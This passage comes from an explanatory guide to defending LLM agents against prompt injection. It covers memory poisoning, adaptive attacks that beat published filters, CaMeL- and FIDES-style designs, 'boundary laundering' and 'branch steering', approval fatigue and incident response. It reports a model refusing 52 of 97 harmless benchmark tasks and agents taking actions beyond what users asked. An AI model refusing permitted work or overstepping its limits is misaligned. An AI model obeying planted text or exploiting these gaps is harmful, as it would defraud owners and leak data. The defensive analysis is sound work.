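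The control has to cover every program that writes to the agent's memory. In some products, a separate program reads the conversation afterwards and selects what to save, so a rule that covers only the agent's own tools would have no effect on it. Pulipaka and colleagues found that some defences reduced the number of false memories stored but worked unevenly across models and against adaptive attacks. A rule in the memory store, such as a ban on saving web addresses or payment details, doesn't depend on the model in the same way, but it blocks only the kinds of memory it lists.

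Because some false memories will get through, the memory store should record when and in which session the agent saved each entry. After an attack, the owner can delete everything saved since the planted document arrived and check whether other agents copied any of it.

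## Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Narrow credentials and controlled memory limit the damage after planted text has redirected an agent. Developers can also try to prevent the redirection, either by making the model less likely to follow planted instructions or by building the surrounding software so that untrusted text can't add an action even when the model obeys it.

### Training, marking and filtering

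A developer can train a model on examples of planted instructions and reward it for continuing the user's task. The software can also mark untrusted text as data, or pass it through a filter, usually a smaller model, that blocks text that looks like an attack.

These defences suit almost any agent because they leave it free to choose its own actions, but filters cause false alarms. In *AgentVisor*, Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several defences on AgentDojo. With no attack under way, their agent completed 85 per cent of its tasks without a filter and 40 per cent with one published detector.

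Even a low false positive rate can affect many jobs. The filter that Paul and Nandy built for their six-agent system had a false positive rate of 2.3 per cent. If a job involves 15 messages between agents and the errors are independent, the filter will block at least one harmless message in about 29 per cent of jobs.

#### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Most developers of such defences had tested them against fixed lists of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt. The attacks came from automated methods that repeatedly revised an attack according to its results, and from a competition with more than 500 human participants. Some of the 12 defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, but the table shows results only for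 defences against planted instructions.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so the model can tell instructions from data | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter text with a separate model | Above 90% |
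| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate model | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's task and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, attack success rates had been as low as 1 per cent for the first two defences, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2 per cent. The tests differed, so the rows can't be compared closely. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

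These rates apply to a determined attacker, not an average hostile email. Nasr and colleagues assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power, and their automated attacks on filters used the filter's confidence score, which an outsider would rarely see. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, which matters because most of the planted text that researchers found on the open web came from a few dozen templates.

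The evidence for newer defences often has the same gap. In AgentVisor, a second model checks each tool call against the user's request without reading the raw untrusted text. Ying and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.65 per cent and only a 1.45 per cent loss in completed tasks. But they tested it against seven kinds of hand-written attack, none adapted to the defence. In the tests of indirect injection, six of the seven succeeded less than 4 per cent of the time even against an unprotected agent.

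### Can better models solve the problem?

The attack success rates that developers publish for new models have fallen, and some independent results suggest the same trend. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran 949 attack cases against each of five models. Without added defences, attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time against OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5.

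Training might also keep helping if developers generate new attacks against their own models throughout the process. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, this approach gave meaningful protection against the kind of attack used in training, while training on a fixed set of attacks failed.

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre still doubts any of this will remove the problem completely, because the model doesn't separate instructions from data. He warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. He also warns against products whose makers claim to "stop" prompt injection.

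The two views are compatible. A model can become steadily harder to hijack without ever offering a guarantee, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result of zero may reflect the attacks in their benchmark. The practical disagreement is over how much remaining risk an owner can accept. A resistant model may be enough for an agent that labels incoming mail, but if the agent can send $50,000, its owner would have to trust, after every model update, that nobody will find a wording the tests missed.

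More caution can also make a model less useful. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' benchmark. The researchers suspect that the model associated the test environment with attacks, so the refusals may not carry over to ordinary work.

David C recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under it, an agent that has read a supplier's email could do only what the supplier could do, such as submit an invoice or ask about a payment.

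### Six design patterns

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to agent design. They require that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be "impossible" for that text to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can meet this standard, so each of their six patterns makes the agent somewhat less flexible.

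| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted data | Change what goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a limited answer, such as yes or no | Make that answer wrong |
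| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text without tools | Falsify the values it extracts |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a complete program before any untrusted data arrives | Falsify the values the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query | Influence the query but not the later reply |

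"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" gives the example of an agent that looks for this month's invoices among a company's files and emails them to the accounts department. If a single model reads all the files, one malicious file could make it email other documents to the attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still get a malicious file labelled as an invoice, but could do the same by writing an invoice.

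The online shop could restrict its support agent in a similar way. The model would read a complaint and return one of three answers: refund, replace or ask a person. Ordinary software would take the order number from the customer's account. A planted instruction might still get its author an undeserved refund, but it couldn't change another customer's address or refund another customer's order.

### CaMeL, step by step

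CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is the most developed version of the code-then-execute pattern. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's parts. Suppose a clerk selects a message and tells the agent, "Pay the invoice in this email."

1. **Planning.** A privileged model receives the clerk's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program to fetch the email, extract the supplier's name, the amount and the account number, and pay that amount to that account.
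2. **Fetching.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it under a variable name, with a label recording where it came from and who may read it. The privileged model never sees the contents.
3. **Extracting.** The program passes the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools. This model has to return a name, an amount and an account number in a fixed format.
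4. **Tracking.** The interpreter labels all three values as coming from the email. Anything the program calculates from them inherits the label. The labels are a record of provenance, meaning where each piece of data came from.
5. **Checking.** Before making the payment, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that the owner has written. The function examines the tool, the values going into it and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

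Now suppose an attacker has planted text in the email. The table assumes that the quarantined model obeys it completely.

| What the planted text demands | Result |
|---|---|
| Forward the clerk's mailbox to a stranger | Fails, because the program has no call that sends email |
| Change the supplier's bank details on file | Fails, because the program has no call that edits records |
| Make a second payment | Fails, because the program has only one payment call |
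| Pay a different account or a larger amount | Succeeds unless the policy prevents it |

The first three demands fail because the quarantined model can only return values, and values can't add lines to the program. The false account number works without a new line because the program was already going to pay whatever account the email named. The money is still lost, even though the agent was deceived rather than hijacked.

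#### Writing a policy for the payment

Nikolaou and colleagues give an example of a policy that would catch the false number. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

send money ⇒ not (recipient tainted or amount tainted)

A value is tainted if it depends on an untrusted source. The rule therefore allows a payment only when the recipient and the amount both come from sources the owner trusts. This would stop the attacker, but it would also block payment of every genuine invoice that the clerk asked the agent to pay this way, because both values always come from the email.

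The firm needs another source for the payment details. The program could take the account number from the supplier's record and the amount from the purchase order. But if it looks up the record using the supplier's name from the email, the account number still depends on the email and inherits its untrusted label, so the policy denies the payment again. Without this rule, text planted in the email could select any supplier in the database.

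The clerk can avoid the problem by naming the supplier and the order in the request. The program can then get the account and the amount without using the email, and the quarantined model only has to check whether the invoice matches the order. Alternatively, the policy could accept any account on a payee list that the agent can't edit. At worst, the attacker could then send money to the wrong approved supplier.

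This protection works only if the request contains no untrusted text. If the clerk pastes the email's text into the request instead of selecting the message, the privileged model reads the planted text as the clerk's own words. The labels must also be correct. A firm that labels its whole customer database as trusted is wrongly trusting the entries that customers write.

### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a related system from Microsoft researchers. CaMeL's planner writes the whole program in advance, while the planner in FIDES chooses one action at a time. This is safe because the software replaces untrusted results with variable names before the planner sees them.

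FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Combined data is untrusted if any part of it is untrusted, which Costa and colleagues write as T ⊔ U = U. A policy can require that the choice of a consequential action, and every value going into it, be labelled T.

Other labels record who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read a memo, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read a spreadsheet, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. A policy can then block any email that would send the summary to someone else. A list of permitted network destinations can't do this, because an agent that may use the mail server can still send sensitive data in a plausible email (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025).

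Sometimes the planner's next step depends on what an email says. The planner can reveal the text, but the software then treats the whole conversation as untrusted and the policy blocks consequential actions. Or it can query a quarantined model whose output is restricted to a fixed form, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer can't contain an instruction, so the owner may let the planner act on it. For example, the planner could have the quarantined model check whether an email contains a meeting request, and create a calendar entry if the answer is yes. Text planted in the email could make the answer wrong but couldn't add a different action.

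#### What FIDES stopped and what it cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without policies and none against FIDES with policies. No attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent either once they added policies to it. So the policies provided the security, and the hidden variables let the agent do more work under those policies.

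The count of zero successful attacks against FIDES with policies covers only actions that the policies forbid. Three attacks succeeded under AgentDojo's own checks, but Costa and colleagues excluded cases in which the system had blocked the action, the policy allowed it, or the attack only altered text. An altered summary could still mislead its reader.

The next table shows the share of ordinary tasks each agent completed when it was not under attack. The second column gives the share of tasks in which the right steps depend on data the agent has not yet read.

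| Environment | Steps depend on data | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 5% | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 10% | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 44% | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 43% | 93% | 20% | 48% |

In banking, the security policies reduced the agent's usefulness by almost half. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies forbid when a stranger might have written the file. A more capable model can't complete those tasks unless the owner relaxes the policy.

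The travel tasks are different because few of them depend on unread data. The agent failed many travel tasks because GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of them, up from 41 per cent with GPT-4o. Better models therefore prevent some of these failures, even if they never become immune to planted text.

### Is the comparison fair?

Accounts differ on how much defences like CaMeL reduce task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) estimates that systems like CaMeL and FIDES reduce task completion by up to 30 per cent on the same benchmark.

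Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that such comparisons make the unprotected agent look better than it should, because they let it act without human approval. Many products require a person to approve consequential actions. In Microsoft's code editor, for example, GitHub's Copilot Chat can read without approval but needs it for other tool calls. A system that can show an action is safe can take that action without asking for approval.

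They therefore measured how many tasks an agent completes with at most k approvals. With k at zero and OpenAI's o3-mini as the model, an ordinary agent that must get approval for every consequential action completed 24.3 per cent of tasks, and FIDES completed 50.1 per cent. Prudentia, their successor to FIDES, completed 59.1 per cent because its planner is given the policies and avoids steps that would break them. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES across all the tasks (19.2 against 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks in total.

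The argument is persuasive for an owner who would otherwise require approvals, but not for one who already lets a resistant model act freely, because that owner would get fewer tasks completed without reducing approvals. Kolluri and colleagues also acknowledge that policies don't catch mistakes a model makes without being hijacked, so a firm might still want a person to check large payments.

### Tests on recent models

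Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on teams of agents, in which an orchestrator gives work to specialists. They split AgentDojo's tools among the specialists and ran CaMeL on every agent without policies. This table shows the attack success rates.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | CaMeL with provenance kept between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
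| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The few attacks that got through CaMeL all worked the same way. One agent treated a web page or database entry as untrusted, then included it in a message to another agent. The second agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planner read the planted text and could add actions to its program. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering" and prove, under mild assumptions, that any team of such agents with a tool that returns untrusted data is vulnerable to it.

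The proposed remedy is to send instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data keeps its labels when it moves to the next agent. A firm that buys several secure agents and connects them with ordinary messages could lose the protection it paid for.

On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points. Keeping provenance between agents reduced completion for those two by less than one further point. The planner has to know the format of the data because it writes a program to process data it will never see. The researchers therefore first had to describe the exact format of every tool's output, and an owner would have to do the same.

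In this test, CaMeL made GPT-5.5 less useful and prevented no attacks, since none succeeded without it. The reason to use it with a strong model is to protect against attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain. CaMeL limits the agent to the actions in its program however an attacker words the planted text, and testing a model can't establish such a limit. Whether this protection justifies a loss of 13 points depends mainly on what a hijacked agent could do.

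These figures come from benchmarks, not from companies' daily work. *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a proposal for business use, describes engineering work that remains. For example, it recommends replacing the restricted Python that CaMeL's planner writes, because some Python features make it hard to verify where data will go.

### Checking the plan before it runs

Software can also inspect a complete program before any of it runs. The guide *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes checking the plan against fixed policies and then preventing any changes to it. CaMeLoT adds such a check to CaMeL.

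CaMeLoT converts the program into a diagram of every path it could take and tests each path against the owner's rules. A rule can cover the order of events, which a check on one call can't easily do. For example, an accounts department might require the program to compare the invoice with the purchase order before making any payment. If a path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT describes that path to the planner, which tries to repair the program. The firm therefore avoids discovering the problem halfway through a job, after some records have changed. The check simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

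### Agents that operate a screen

Fixed plans are harder to use for an agent that works by looking at a screen and clicking, because a planner that can't see the screen has to prepare for every pop-up and failed click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to this work. The planner's programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks. The adapted agents kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of the strongest ordinary agents.

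The remaining attacks are also harder to stop. Foerster and colleagues showed that a fake cookie notice in an advertisement could lead the agent to an attacker's site, because closing cookie notices was already part of its program. In this attack, which they call "branch steering", the attacker influences which of the planned actions the agent takes without adding new ones.

A policy is little help when an agent works by clicking on a screen. The policy can check the recipient and amount in a payment call, but a click contains only a screen position, and the same click might close a notice or confirm a purchase. An owner who wants firm limits should connect the agent to the accounting system's own tools instead of having it operate the accounting website.

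### Taking tools away after the first untrusted read

A simpler way to follow Willison and Bista's rule is for the software to withdraw an agent's dangerous tools as soon as the agent reads untrusted text, and withhold them for the rest of the task. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the conditions under which this prevents leaks.

Dongol compares the agent with an imaginary copy that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure if it leaks nothing that the copy wouldn't also leak. Under this standard, an assistant whose job includes telling strangers when its user is free can do so, but it can't add a password reset code. Dongol proved that withdrawing every tool an injected instruction could call meets the standard for any fixed plan. The proof assumes that each injected instruction triggers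 a single call and that when the model obeys doesn't depend on the secret data.

The agent has to lose its sending tool no later than when it first reads untrusted text. If it reads an email, then a confidential file, and only then loses the tool, instructions planted in the email can get the agent to use the tool before it is gone.

An agent that must reply to the email it has just read can't work this way. Dongol also points out that a system that denies every call would pass the security test, so an owner has to measure separately how many tasks it completes. The proof covers only data leaks, not a hijacked agent that pays the wrong person without leaking anything.

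### Choosing a design

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls will complete it whatever the data contains. Such tasks suit a fixed plan. "Send my manager a summary of today's emails" qualifies because the steps are the same every day, but "Do everything on my to-do list" doesn't, because the list determines the steps. The owner can sort the agent's usual requests this way before buying or building anything.

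| Task | Suitable design | What planted text could still change |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a named supplier for a named order | Fixed program with a payment policy | Whether the payment goes ahead |
| Pick out invoices from incoming mail | A separate model for each email, answering yes or no | How the agent sorts that email |
| Summarise a mailbox for its owner | Withdrawal of outgoing tools before the first email | The wording of the summary |
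| Carry out a to-do list that other people can edit | A person checks the list before the agent acts on it | Anything that person overlooks |
| Fix a software bug using error reports and web pages | A free-ranging agent in an isolated environment with few credentials | Any action inside those limits |

Many jobs that seem to need an autonomous agent have only one step that requires judgement, such as sorting a complaint. The owner can give that step to a quarantined model with a short list of permitted answers and leave the other steps, such as issuing the refund, to a fixed program.

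For work that can't be divided like this, such as most debugging and open-ended research, the owner has to rely more on the model. A model that does well against adaptive attacks is worth paying for, and a filter that may catch cruder attempts is worth using if it doesn't block too much real work. Neither justifies widening the agent's permissions.

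## Approving, detecting and reversing actions

Even a well-designed agent sometimes has to take a step that no fixed program covers, and a company can require a person to approve that step first. But people review badly when an agent asks for approval too often, so the company has to choose which actions need approval, limit the rest, and prepare to undo any that go wrong.

### Which actions need a person

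In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from five countries published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They also recommend that the system's designers or operators decide which actions need approval, because an agent that made this decision itself could be persuaded not to ask for approval.

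A company can sort actions by size, by whether it could undo them, and by whether the agent has done the same thing before with the same recipient. Size alone is a poor guide, because changing a supplier's bank account costs nothing at the time but redirects every later payment. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out that an agent can stay within a card's spending limit and still exceed its purchasing authority, for instance by buying a laptop with a card meant for train tickets. Like a payment cap, a size threshold also has to cover totals, such as the amount paid to each recipient over a week or a month.

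*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a simple way to apply such a classification. Software first blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then allows anything on a list of low-risk ones, and sends the remainder to a person. For an agent in an accounts department, the rules might look like this:

| Proposed action | Size | Can the firm undo it? | New? | Rule |
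|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label an email as an invoice | None | Yes | No | Allow |
| Pay the usual $300 phone bill | Small | Sometimes | No | Allow within a daily total |
| Pay $20,000 to a first-time supplier | Large | Sometimes | Yes | Ask a person |
| Change a supplier's bank account | All later payments | Only until the next payment | Yes | Block, and have an employee do it |
| Email the supplier list to an outsider | Every supplier | No | Yes | Block |

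Companies have long had different people order goods, approve invoices and send payments. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an agent with access to email, purchasing, accounts and payments can combine these separate roles under one identity.

When an agent works overnight, nobody is available to approve its actions. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, such systems have an approval step only where a developer has built one. The agent could queue large payments, and the payment system could hold them until an employee can review them in the morning.

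### What the approver needs to see

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Text planted in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the individual invoice entries into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains what the user wanted to keep private.

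The researchers had 80 volunteers each decide on 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
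| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, since only 20 people used each. Even with the best screen, volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

The facts on the better screens came from software that recorded the agent's actual tool calls. An agent's summary is unsuitable because planted text can influence it, and a hijacked agent might describe the file as "invoice totals". For a payment, the screen should show the recipient, account number and amount exactly as the payment system will use them, and the date that account was last changed. The payment system should reject the payment if any of these change after approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests also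 showing whether the user could recover from the action. Approval is valid only if the person gives it through a channel the agent cannot reach.

### The arithmetic of attention

Suppose a firm makes 400 payments a day and a careful check takes three minutes. Checking every payment would take 20 hours a day, the full-time work of two and a half people. One person checking them all in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each, without a break. Checking only the riskiest 5 per cent, or 20 payments, would take one hour.

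The shorter review can also catch more fraud. Suppose 90 per cent of fraudulent payments fall within the riskiest 5 per cent of payments, and a careful reviewer who checks only those spots 80 per cent of the fraudulent ones. The firm then stops 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent of the fraud. A hurried reviewer who checks every payment might stop only 15 per cent.

These percentages are invented, and the result depends on how well the firm ranks its payments. Ordinary software should rank them by facts that an attacker can't easily change, such as the amount and the age of the account record. An attacker who learns the rules will try to stay below them, so the firm should also check a random sample of the other payments. Checking ten more payments would take half an hour.

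### How carefully people review frequent requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

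In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, so they seem to consider a question more carefully when it is rarer and more substantial.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the requests with an automatic safety check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Still, the results fit other evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that gaps in user review contributed to the damage in 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of the 105, the agent had automatic approval, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the user saw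 a command but not what it would do to the files.

Letting people write their own permission rules may not help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what they had requested. One group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" as the rule for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved much of what the agent asked for. People had approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that the agent carried out in this group. The share of excess actions the group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who decided on every action individually. The experiment had no attacker, but an approver faces the same decision when planted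 text causes the excess action.

The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study refused between 45 and 76 per cent of unsafe requests, a much higher share than Anthropic's testers did. The tasks differed, but the volunteers probably did better partly because half of their requests were unsafe and they made only a dozen decisions. A company's approvers may see one bad request in thousands, so Anthropic's figure is probably a better guide to routine approvals. A long run of approvals is also a poor reason to widen an agent's permissions, since *Let the Agent Do It?* found that it may reflect fatigue and pressure to finish rather than trust.

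### Limits and delays in place of more prompts

When a company can settle a question in advance, a ban or a fixed limit is usually better than another request for approval. A fixed limit works as well on the 400th payment as on the first, and it needs no judgement when a payment is made. If a connected system enforces the limit, a hijacked agent can't use persuasion to get around it.

Delays add to this by making an action reversible for a while. The company can hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, keep deleted files for 30 days where the agent can't remove them, or hold refunds overnight. Suppose the refund system allows an agent at most L dollars of refunds an hour, holds each refund for W hours, and staff stop a hijacked agent and cancel everything still on hold D hours after the attack starts. The most the company can lose is:

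L × (D − W), or nothing if D is less than W

If a hijacked agent can issue up to $500 in refunds an hour and nobody notices for 30 hours, the company could lose $15,000 without a hold. Holding each refund for 24 hours reduces the loss to $3,000, because only refunds from the first six hours will have been paid. If staff noticed within a day, the loss would be zero. The hold therefore has to be longer than the company usually takes to detect a problem, which it can estimate by staging a drill. A 24-hour hold also makes every honest customer wait a day for a refund.

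Automatic checks can enforce rules too complex for a simple limit. Hossain and colleagues also tested software that tracked where each file's contents came from and blocked actions that broke the user's instructions. With one small model, the number of attack runs that ended in an unauthorised action fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed harmless tasks fell only from 104 to 100. Attacks adapted to the software led to unauthorised actions in 12 runs. When the software could see only part of the agent's activity, it blocked much more legitimate work, and the agent completed 77 per cent of the harmless tasks.

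Automatic checks don't remove the need for people altogether. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Tracing an action to the text behind it

When a payment turns out to be wrong, the company needs to find the text that led to it, because the same text may have caused other actions. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group, lists what to record:

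- the time of each action and the user or program behind it
- the model's full input and output, and the model's version
- the documents that the agent retrieved
- every tool call
- a tracking number that links the records from different systems

In one example, a hijacked agent changed a supplier's account number on 3 March. The ledger's history shows the time of the change and a tracking number, which can be used to find the tool call and the model run that produced it. The saved input for that run contains the clerk's request to enter one invoice, the invoice itself and the attacker's white text. The record of the mailbox search shows which email the invoice came from.

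*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent OpenClaw, describes tracing an action to a user's message, a memory entry, a scheduled job or the agent's own earlier reasoning. If the source is a memory entry, investigators need the log of the session that saved it, which may be months old. Some actions still cannot be attributed.

A log shows which texts were in the model's input, but not which one caused the action. An investigator can test whether a suspicious text caused it by running the saved input many times, with and without that text, in an isolated copy of the system. The company must also keep the original output, because a model may respond differently to the same input. It should save a copy of what the agent read too, since a web page or shared document can change afterwards.

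Such logs contain every confidential document the agent has opened, so the company must restrict who can read them and decide how long to keep them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise giving agents no write access to logs and having a person review any request to delete them.

### Signs of a hijacking

Three kinds of change are worth watching for:

- **A new recipient.** The agent pays an account, emails an address or contacts a website for the first time. This is more suspicious if the address first appeared in something the agent had just read.
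- **An unusual volume.** An agent that normally opens 20 customer records a day opens 2,000.
- **An action unrelated to the task.** A clerk asks the agent to enter an invoice, and it edits a supplier's record.

Only the last of these would have exposed the change to the paper supplier's account before any money moved, because the change affected only one record and the new account number had not yet received a payment. But software can detect an action unrelated to the agent's task only if it has a record of that task, which Li recommends keeping.

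Hijacking is hard to detect because a hijacked agent uses permissions it really has. In a hypothetical case from the agencies' guidance, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent, then alters contracts and approves payments under the agent's name. The resulting logs "appear legitimate and delay detection". The Coalition for Secure AI cites a similar real incident from 2025, in which an agent integration gave an attacker access to more than 700 companies' Salesforce environments for ten days without triggering an alert. The coalition's short account doesn't mention planted text, so this may not have been a hijacking, but the incident shows how long an intruder can go unnoticed while using access that a company has granted.

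More sensitive alarms also flag more genuine payments. Suppose an alarm wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 400 daily payments, and a real hijacking occurs once in 1,000 days, as in the earlier example. Staff would see about 4,000 false alarms for every real one and would soon learn to dismiss them. Combining signs helps, for instance by flagging only large payments to recently changed accounts. The payment system can also hold flagged payments automatically, so that an employee who overlooks an alarm delays a genuine payment instead of letting a fraudulent one through.

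### What to do after a hijacking

The company should decide beforehand who may shut an agent down, and practise doing it. The response then has seven steps.

1. **Stop the agent.** Staff should cut off its tools, cancel its scheduled jobs and freeze any actions on hold. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man recommends stopping ongoing harm first and allows for switching the agent to read-only tools. Read-only tools are not enough if the agent may be leaking data. The Coalition for Secure AI wants investigators to copy the evidence before containment, which could cost time while money is leaving. Pausing the agent's machine without deleting it usually satisfies both aims.

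2. **Revoke every credential and confirm the revocation.** This includes the agent's own login, any keys it could read and any tokens it could have created. Staff should try each old credential and check that the connected system rejects it, which would have revealed the surviving token at Cline.

3. **Preserve the logs.** Many systems delete old records automatically, so someone has to turn that off. Investigators need copies of the agent's memory, settings and instructions, as well as the logs of the connected systems, which the agent could not have altered.

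4. **Clear the memory.** Once they have a copy, staff can delete the suspect entries from the agent's memory and from any shared notes. They also have to remove the planted text from the mailbox, ticket or document, or the agent will read it again.

5. **Find the downstream changes.** The search should cover everything the agent did since the planted text arrived, and everything that other systems did as a result. Cline checked every release from the eight weeks in which it had been exposed, across four distribution channels. It also compared its npm packages with the source code file by file, and found no other unauthorised release.

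6. **Reverse the changes.** Restoring a whole database to an earlier date would also erase genuine work, so it is usually better to correct individual entries. Order matters. The company must restore the supplier's account number before it releases payments on hold. The agent should not do this work itself. A DevOps engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) warns that an agent can make one mistake and then worsen it with further actions based on the first.

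7. **Retest before restarting.** Staff should repeat the original attack and variations of it on an isolated copy. Microsoft notes that the same input may produce a different result tomorrow, so one clean test proves little. By the 3/n rule from the section on testing, staff need about 60 independent clean tests to support a claim that the attack now works less than 5 per cent of the time. The agent can then return in stages, starting with tasks that change nothing.

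Some harm will remain after the sixth step. The table marks what the company cannot undo.

| What the agent did | Can the company reverse it? | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a record | Yes, if the system keeps earlier versions | Payments or deliveries based on the false record |
| Deleted files | Yes, from a backup the agent couldn't reach | Work done since the backup |
| Requested a payment that is still on hold | Yes | A late payment, if it was genuine |
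| Sent a bank transfer | Sometimes, if the bank acts in time | Any money the recipient has already moved |
| Published software | Only partly, by withdrawing it | Copies that users have installed |
| Sent cryptocurrency | **No** | The whole loss, unless the recipient returns it |
| Disclosed private data | **No** | Every copy the attacker made |

Cline could replace its unauthorised release but had to ask users to remove the unwanted program from their own computers. After a data leak, a company can change any exposed passwords and warn the people affected. It may also have to notify regulators by a deadline that depends on the country, the industry and the kind of data, so it should involve its lawyers from the first day.
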